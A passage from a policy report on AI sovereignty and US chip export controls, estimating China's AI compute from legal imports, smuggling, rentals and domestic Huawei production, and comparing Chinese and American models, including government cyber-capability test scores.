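| Stored open-weight models | No estimate | A developer or government that ends access | Developers that stop publishing their best models |
| Legal control of data and power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data | Loss of supply |
| Models for national languages | Under $10 million each | Neglect by foreign developers | Falling behind the frontier |
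| Regional pooling | No estimate | Costs too high for one small country | Quarrels between members |
| Independent testing and skills | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or run AI systems | Emigration of specialists |

The layers work best together. A power-grid operator, for example, would use models from two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and keep an open-weight model as a backup. It should store the backup on its own machines, because a foreign government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as a chatbot. If the operator regularly practised switching to the backup, another sudden withdrawal would leave it with a weaker service instead of none. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led American start-ups and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia to defend access to open models.

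A stored model is useless without enough chips to run it. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 for its open-weight Kimi K3. At Leicht's upper figure of $100,000 per chip, including the data centre:

64 × $100,000 = $6.4 million

A budget of $100 million would therefore buy about 15 such systems. That might cover the most sensitive work of a small country's ministries, but its businesses would still rely on foreign clouds.

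Spreading purchases over several suppliers helps only if they can fail separately. A country that buys from both Amazon and Microsoft can switch if one raises its prices, but it loses both if Washington orders them to stop supplying it. Both companies are also subject to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about this law even among American allies. Späth thinks buyers have real bargaining power over computing capacity and talent, where there are several suppliers, but almost none where a single company controls a step in the supply chain, as ASML does.

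Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call a similar approach "managed interdependence" in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They want governments to map their dependencies at each layer, decide which ones they can realistically reduce, and insist on technical standards that make it easier to change suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings and benefit when countries keep buying from abroad, though the report says the donations did not influence its findings. Chatham House also proposes a reserve fund and contracts with substitute suppliers that governments negotiate before they need them. It warns that mixing American, Chinese and European technology takes skilled engineers and may make all three sides suspicious. It thinks the approach best suits countries such as Singapore and Japan.

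Regional pooling has a mixed record in Europe. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had its own capital, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, while Gaia-X had little money and no single organisation in charge of a product. Pooling also doesn't change where the chips come from. India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, and one of its new supercomputers combines Emirati finance with American chips.

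Brookings proposes using public purchasing to give shared projects their first customers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1 per cent would be €20 billion, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Brookings suggests starting with uses such as power grids and hospitals, where legal control of the system matters more than its price. However, buyers might pay more for worse products, and world trade rules limit how far they can exclude foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a weaker version, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set criteria other than price for public purchases of cloud and AI services. It was still a proposal in September.

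Britain shows how far a fairly rich country can get with this approach. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) in the year after January 2025, largely because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 adds £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a national supercomputer expected in 2030. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. But a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can buy most of the layers they identify but still has to negotiate for access to the best American models.

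They also warn against letting AI projects crowd out ordinary computer security. Most attackers still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so money spent fixing those probably protects a country more than money spent training a model.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that countries without frontier developers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This may well bring larger gains than building another national model. It would also make a cutoff more damaging, so a country that adopts AI quickly needs a larger fallback than one that adopts it slowly.

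### Aligning with one power

A government can also accept dependence on one supplier if the terms are good enough. Chatham House sees alignment as a reasonable choice for countries that face serious security threats, lack technical capacity or already have close ties with one of the two AI powers. These countries get the best technology sooner and avoid the cost of combining several systems. In return, they may have to accept their partner's standards and stay away from its rivals, and they run the risk that it will become unwilling or unable to supply them.

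The United Arab Emirates has obtained the best-known terms. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht called its 2025 negotiations the only semi-public success of this kind by a middle power, and attributed that success to its money and energy. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Few countries can offer anything similar. Even the Emirates still needs American approval, and G42's licence of November 2025 covered only about 7 per cent of the yearly chip supply in the headline deal.

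Washington now presents such partnerships as a way for other countries to gain sovereignty. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that partners decide how their AI systems are set up and governed, but the chips, frontier models and cloud services still come from the United States or remain under its control. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants better public services, but it offers little to one that fears what Washington might order its suppliers to do.

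Some countries are trying to align with both sides. Kazakhstan, for example, has signed the Pax Silica declaration and joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. It also built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI. If the State Department sent its draft letter and enforced it, Kazakhstan would have to choose between them.

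A country that gives up other suppliers weakens its bargaining position, though it may notice only later. By the logic of Clayton and colleagues' model, if access is worth 100 and dropping other partners cuts the value of a buyer's best alternative from 70 to 50, the supplier can demand up to 50 instead of 30. Aligned countries should therefore get their guarantees in writing before they cut other ties, and Chatham House advises them to keep enough engineers to run an alternative if the terms get worse. Developers in the Emirates still build on Alibaba's open-weight models, so the country has kept part of its alternative.

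## Have the controls limited China's computing power?

Arguments for and against selling chips to China both depend on guesses about how much computing power China already has. Chinese companies get computing power by buying foreign chips legally, buying Chinese chips, smuggling chips in, and renting chips in other countries. No government publishes a full count, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts, customs records, indictments and press reports.

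*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, covers all four and mostly counts chips acquired by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
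| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips. Each has 15 per cent of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion undervalues them for running trained models, where the H20's fast memory can make it as useful as an H100.

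Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese H100-equivalents. These may be less useful than they seem, since nobody outside China has thoroughly tested large Huawei clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* similarly warns that although Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power by rated speed, its chips may not reach that speed in practice.

A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. However, the second analyst admits to much guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

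Estimates of the chips inside China, which leave out rentals, also roughly agree. ChinaTalk's figures add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 is in China, or about 2 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so some agreement is expected. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that gave 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

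### Counting smuggled chips

The most detailed study of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the study estimates the total separately at each of these two points.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations. It left out attempts that are known to have failed. The biggest case involves about 80,000 chips in servers made by the American company Supermicro. Roughly half were B200s, which Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100s each:

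80,000 × (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 140,000 H100-equivalents

The cases together come to about 282,000. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. US prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to a front company, but they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the servers did.

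Epoch AI then has to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25 per cent of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which Epoch AI considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also expects investigators to detect a larger share than in some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

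The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents. This implies that the model counts roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged cases as real deliveries, since dividing 130,000 by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives 520,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate. The same deliveries would imply about 160,000 H100-equivalents at a rate of 80 per cent and 1.3 million at 10 per cent.

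The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of black-market sellers by their sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, with users arranging the rest themselves. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives a rough idea of the result:

75.5 × 1,565 / 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips in 2024

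Epoch AI's full simulation of both years gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Blending the two estimates, with more weight on the alleged cases, gives the headline figure of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6million. This range is narrower than that of either estimate because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the averaging. But both estimates draw on several of the same cases, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

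According to Epoch AI's comparison, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up 19 per cent of the chips in China at the low end of the estimated range for smuggling, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the high end.

Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) introduced the seller-based method, and its central estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation. Such numbers are fragile. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Supermicro indictment, which became news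 while it was working on the estimate.

Only a tiny part of this trade appears in documents that name the chips. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months (C4ADS, 2026). It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says these figures are almost certainly an undercount.

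Trade statistics suggest much larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the same value per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

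Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found a similar mismatch with Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the mismatch is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If that were all eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each, China would receive about 550,000 H100-equivalents that year.

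Their headline figure, based largely on private data, is more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Comparing it with Epoch AI's estimate requires converting electricity to computing power. A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts could supply 1.1 million of them. Blackwell chips do more work per watt. Leicht's plan for a frontier developer uses about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, the same power would supply some 820,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

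Either figure is well above Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, while Nanos and colleagues were writing in December 2026. If smuggling continued in 2026 at the pace their trade data suggest, both groups could be right. But outsiders cannot check the private data, so the 1.5-gigawatt figure is weaker evidence than its precision implies.

### The Megaspeed investigation

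The second-largest case in Epoch AI's database is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by late 2025. Nvidia's inspections found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted and counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most were Blackwells. It also allows that none of them may have gone to China.

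A joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November gave a timeline of the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Commerce Department then paused its inquiry at the request of the Justice Department, which took over and is conducting a criminal investigation. According to EconoTimes, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

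A gap in an inventory doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in storage, at unlisted sites or with lawful buyers outside China. Until prosecutors bring a case, the public has no court record to check the allegation against. The outcome matters for the national estimate because Megaspeed and Supermicro account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's alleged cases.

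The case also shows how slowly enforcement can work. Nvidia's sales may have continued for a year or more after the first suspicions. In that time, smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips through only a few large buyers that appear legitimate.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting computing power was legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026, so Chinese companies had little reason to hide it. But it is harder to measure than smuggling because cloud providers do not publish their customers' nationalities. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

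King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The two ends measure different things, and the upper one counts all the compute that anyone could rent. King starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the chips that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and further deductions bring the figure to 9 million. Chinese companies would reach that limit only if they rented all of it.

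The low end of King's range is the total of rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that total if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's central estimate of about 1 million is higher because it allows for undiscovered deals. The biggest uncertainty in that estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance.

Individual deals vary widely in size. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100-equivalents, so it would take 18 deals that size to reach even King's lower figure.

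It seems that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it on the grounds that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres. Training requires fast links among the chips, but the chips can all be in one foreign building while developers send instructions and receive results from China. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia.

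Before the November rule, rentals were on course to grow faster than any other source. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, summarises an October forecast by the Institute for Progress. Counting all four sources, it put China's access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million:

2.8 / 8.8 ≈ 32 per cent

American-designed chips would provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. If all the rented chips are American designs, about 2.9 million of these would have reached China through legal sales or smuggling.

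The forecast is now probably too high, because BIS has since restricted rentals and Nvidia has stopped its H200 shipments. But even if China lost all its rented compute and replaced none of it, it would still have 6 million H100-equivalents under the rest of the forecast, more than the 4.6 million it had in 2026 with rentals included.

### What China would have had without the controls

The controls have limited China's computing power if Chinese companies have less of it than they would have bought in an open market. China's total can grow even if the controls are working, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing too.

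Nvidia reported in late 2023 that products newly subject to export licensing, sold to China and a few other restricted destinations, had recently made up 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. As a rough baseline, China would have received 4 to 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 if it had kept a similar share. By the estimates above, it has about 2 million in the country, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips, or access to a little under 3 million counting rentals.

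This baseline could be too high, because Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2023 in expectation of tighter rules, and because American cloud companies later increased their spending so much that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. The baseline could also be too low, because it measures sales after the first controls had begun. Beijing has also contributed to the shortfall by discouraging purchases of the H20 and limiting imports of the H200.

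Black-market prices are more direct evidence that the controls restrict supply. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one alleged deal, about 2,000 chips that would normally cost $50 million sold for $103 million. Part of the markup pays smugglers for their risk, but a company that could buy the same chips legally would have no reason to pay it. Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's support, which makes a large cluster harder to keep running.

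The controls have therefore probably reduced China's computing power greatly, perhaps by half excluding rentals. It is harder to establish how much that loss has affected Chinese AI models.

### Whether Chinese models are weaker

In July 2026, government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. They compared the model, one of China's best, with American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

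ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. In the other test, the model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (earlier Chinese model) | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
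| Flaws in V8 turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | no figure | 6 or 7 |

The difference on V8 is too large to be due to chance. A model that succeeded on 7 per cent of such tasks would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 41 attempts. Safeguards do not explain the difference either, since the testers switched off those of the American models and Kimi K3's own did not stop it from trying. But the results concern only hacking, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

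Chinese models have also been improving. In November 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Eight months later, Kimi K3 succeeded once at a network attack that only four publicly released closed models had completed before. UK AISI also tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports UK AISI's finding that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026.

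The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about 6.5 months overall, even though the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. That lag is surprisingly short. Belfield thought the largest training runs might grow ten-thousandfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and 2030, or about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would be about two years behind:

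ln 16 / ln 3.7 ≈ 2.1 years

Total computing power is only a rough guide to the size of the largest training run, because a Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one model. Developers that follow others can also learn from published research and avoid repeating experiments that failed elsewhere.

Chinese developers say the shortage matters. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A reporter who visited Moonshot and other companies on a ten-day trip concluded in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that shortages were holding back Chinese AI. The article also mentions an estimate that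 OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Chinese executives may blame chips for weaknesses that have other causes, but DeepSeek's report is harder to dismiss because the company identified a specific defect and proposed more training compute as the remedy.

### Distillation as a way around the shortage

Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a rival's much larger investment, because training a model on the rival's answers needs little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, the short pieces of text that models process. Suppose a model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and learns from 10 billion tokens of copied answers:

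6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could do this in about 14 hours. Distillation helps a company catch up on particular skills, but the company still needs a capable model to start from, which takes far more compute to train, and enough chips to serve its customers.

In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Chinese government has rejected such accusations. Distillation is common and not inherently illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese companies. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that the US government considers distillation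 the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Institute for Progress also lists it among the key factors.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block much advanced hacking help in their public models, so a developer that relied on copying those models' answers would find few in this field. But the British and American testers did not examine how Moonshot trained the model, and a lack of compute for training on hacking tasks would produce the same result.

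### Separating the controls from other causes

The controls may not have caused the gap between American and Chinese models, because a lack of money could also explain it. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought fewer chips even without the controls. European developers haven't caught up with the American leaders either, although they can buy any chip they like. A lack of money is a less convincing explanation for groups such as Tencent and ByteDance, which earn a great deal from other businesses and have shown that they will pay for more chips when they can get them.

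Chinese companies may also be pursuing goals other than frontier performance. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their focus on other kinds of progress both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. A company's lower scores on frontier tests are an effect of the controls if it concentrates on cheap models for factories because it cannot get enough chips, but they are partly a choice if it does so because the government wants those models.

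Comparing Chinese and American models trained with the same amount of compute could help separate these causes. If they performed equally well, the overall gap would come from compute, but if the Chinese models were still worse, the cause would more likely be data, methods or staff. Few developers now publish enough about their training for outsiders to make this comparison, and distillation would complicate it by making some Chinese models look better than their own compute would allow.

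Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap does widen in 2027, timing alone will not show how much each contributed, because both will have tightened at about the same time.

The restriction on rentals, which reaches existing data centres in February 2027, offers a better test, because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others. A company that trained its models on rented chips in Malaysia stands to lose much of its compute, while one that relies on Huawei chips at home loses little. A crackdown on distillation should affect both. Researchers could therefore measure how far each group falls behind the American leaders over the following year:

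effect of losing rented compute ≈ change in lag of companies that rented − change in lag of companies that did not

If the companies that had rented compute were delayed by five months and the others by two, the loss of rented compute would account for about three months of the delay. The comparison would work only if the two groups were otherwise on similar paths. It could also fail if BIS granted many licences or if companies found other chips before the deadline.

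## Do export controls speed up the search for substitutes?

A shortage of foreign chips hurts Chinese AI companies, but it also sends their orders to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, who can spend the money on developing better chips. Critics say that export controls backfire in this way. The controls may shorten their own useful life by making substitutes more profitable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, partly for this reason.

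China would probably have tried to make its own AI chips even without export controls, so the controls backfire only if they cause it to succeed sooner. Even then, they might be worth having. If China would have matched American chips in 2040 without controls but does so in 2035 with them, the United States has a larger lead until 2035 but loses the smaller lead it would have had from 2035 to 2040. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2035 would prefer the larger early lead.

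Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-reliance before 2022 and that wanting a substitute is different from being able to make one. Feith points out that China came to dominate or supply itself in solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. These examples show that Beijing needs no provocation, but also that its industrial policy can work. Chipmakers, however, cannot buy the best lithography machines, whereas Chinese solar firms could buy production equipment from Germany and elsewhere while they learned.

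A simple formula separates the incentive from the ability. Suppose developing a chip costs K, succeeds with probability p and then earns V:

expected gain = p × V − K

If Nvidia's chips are freely on sale, a Chinese company considering a substitute might face a reward for success of V = 20 billion yuan, a probability of success of p = 0.5 and a cost of K = 15 billion. Its expected gain is −5 billion, so it does not try. According to the backfire argument, a ban on Nvidia's chips changes this decision by raising the reward. If V rose to 50 billion, for example, the expected gain would be 10 billion. But if the United States and its allies also withhold chipmaking machines, p might fall to 0.2 and K rise to 20 billion, which would reduce the expected gain to −10 billion. Beijing could make the expected gain positive again by adding 60 billion to the reward, but the probability of success would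 still be 0.2.

Controls on machines give Chinese machine makers the same incentive, one step up the supply chain. Whether the controls backfire therefore depends on how hard each step is to copy.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. In computing power the difference is much wider:

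880,000 / 23,000,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 3.8 per cent

Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. The chips differ mainly in their memory, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
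| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About two-thirds of the chips with high-bandwidth memory therefore rely on foreign supplies, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's earlier chips relied even more on foreign supplies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million processor dies from TSMC through a front company. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for up to 1.5 million chips. Huawei's sales growth in those years came partly from evading export controls, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could produce.

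The lower figure that Feith cites for 2026, 1 to 2 per cent, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares Huawei's output with the American total, which includes Google's and other firms' chips as well as Nvidia's. The choice of total explains little of the difference from Epoch AI. IFP counts in B300s, each worth about 3.8 H100s by total processing performance, so its two totals convert as follows:

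United States: 6.89 million × 3.8 ≈ 26 million H100-equivalents

Huawei: 62,000 to 160,000 × 3.8 ≈ 240,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents

Measured against 26 million, Epoch AI's figure for Huawei would still be 3.4 per cent. The larger cause of the difference from IFP's estimate is the 950PR, the chip with slower memory. Without the roughly 375,000 H100-equivalents it contributes, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 505,000, inside IFP's range. IFP collected its estimates in October 2025, when analysts mostly assumed that a shortage of HBM would cap Huawei's production. Huawei partly escaped that limit by designing a chip that doesn't use HBM. The 950PR is suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it is less suited to writing the answer, which depends more on memory speed, and a count of rated computing power doesn't reflect this weakness.

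More optimistic accounts of China's progress often count chips. J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis expect Huawei and Cambricon to make over a million AI chips in China in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. If each chip matched an Ascend 950, a million would provide as much computing power as about 500,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. This forecast is compatible with IFP's estimate, even though a million chips sounds like rapid catching up.

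Morgan Stanley is optimistic about whole systems. Its analyst Charlie Chan argues in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that better packaging, networks and software are narrowing the effective gap. Huawei connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which helps a company assemble enough computing power for a single large training run but doesn't increase the number of chips China makes. Connecting more chips also uses more electricity, which is less of an obstacle in China than in the United States.

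Huawei can build a thriving business and still fall further behind Nvidia, which is improving too. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes generous assumptions about Huawei's production but still puts its output of computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

### Memory and lithography

Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly from a very low base. CXMT planned in October 2026 to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts CXMT's yield, the share of chips that work well enough to sell, at 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT has to make about 2.8 times as many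 chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones.

CXMT's product also performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT is going ahead because its customers have few alternatives. Huawei and three other Chinese chip firms raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory, with 10 per cent of global revenue, so it has engineers and income to put into HBM, which is harder to make.

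More memory will not close the gap by itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, using only Chinese HBM, would therefore be:

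2026: 1 / (73 × 3) ≈ 0.5 per cent

2028: 1 / (11 × 9) ≈ 1 per cent

A nearly sevenfold improvement in relative memory supply would only double Huawei's share. The remaining problem is the processor. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. IFP cites estimates that only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's Ascend chips were usable, compared with 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwells. Those estimates are at least a year old, and Huawei has since switched to smaller pieces of silicon, which are less likely to contain a defect.

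SMIC needs better lithography machines to advance much further. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has delivered its first five immersion machines to chip plants for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Aishengna plans to make about 20 in 2027, compared with the 90 that Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) quotes JP Morgan analysts who distinguish between making a few machines and making machines that stay accurate over thousands of wafers.

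Aishengna's history somewhat supports the argument that export controls backfire. State investors founded the company in August 2023, ten months after the first general American rule and weeks after the Dutch government published its own restrictions. But it absorbed staff from SMEE, which had been trying to build Chinese lithography machines since 2002, so the controls may have brought money and urgency to an existing project.

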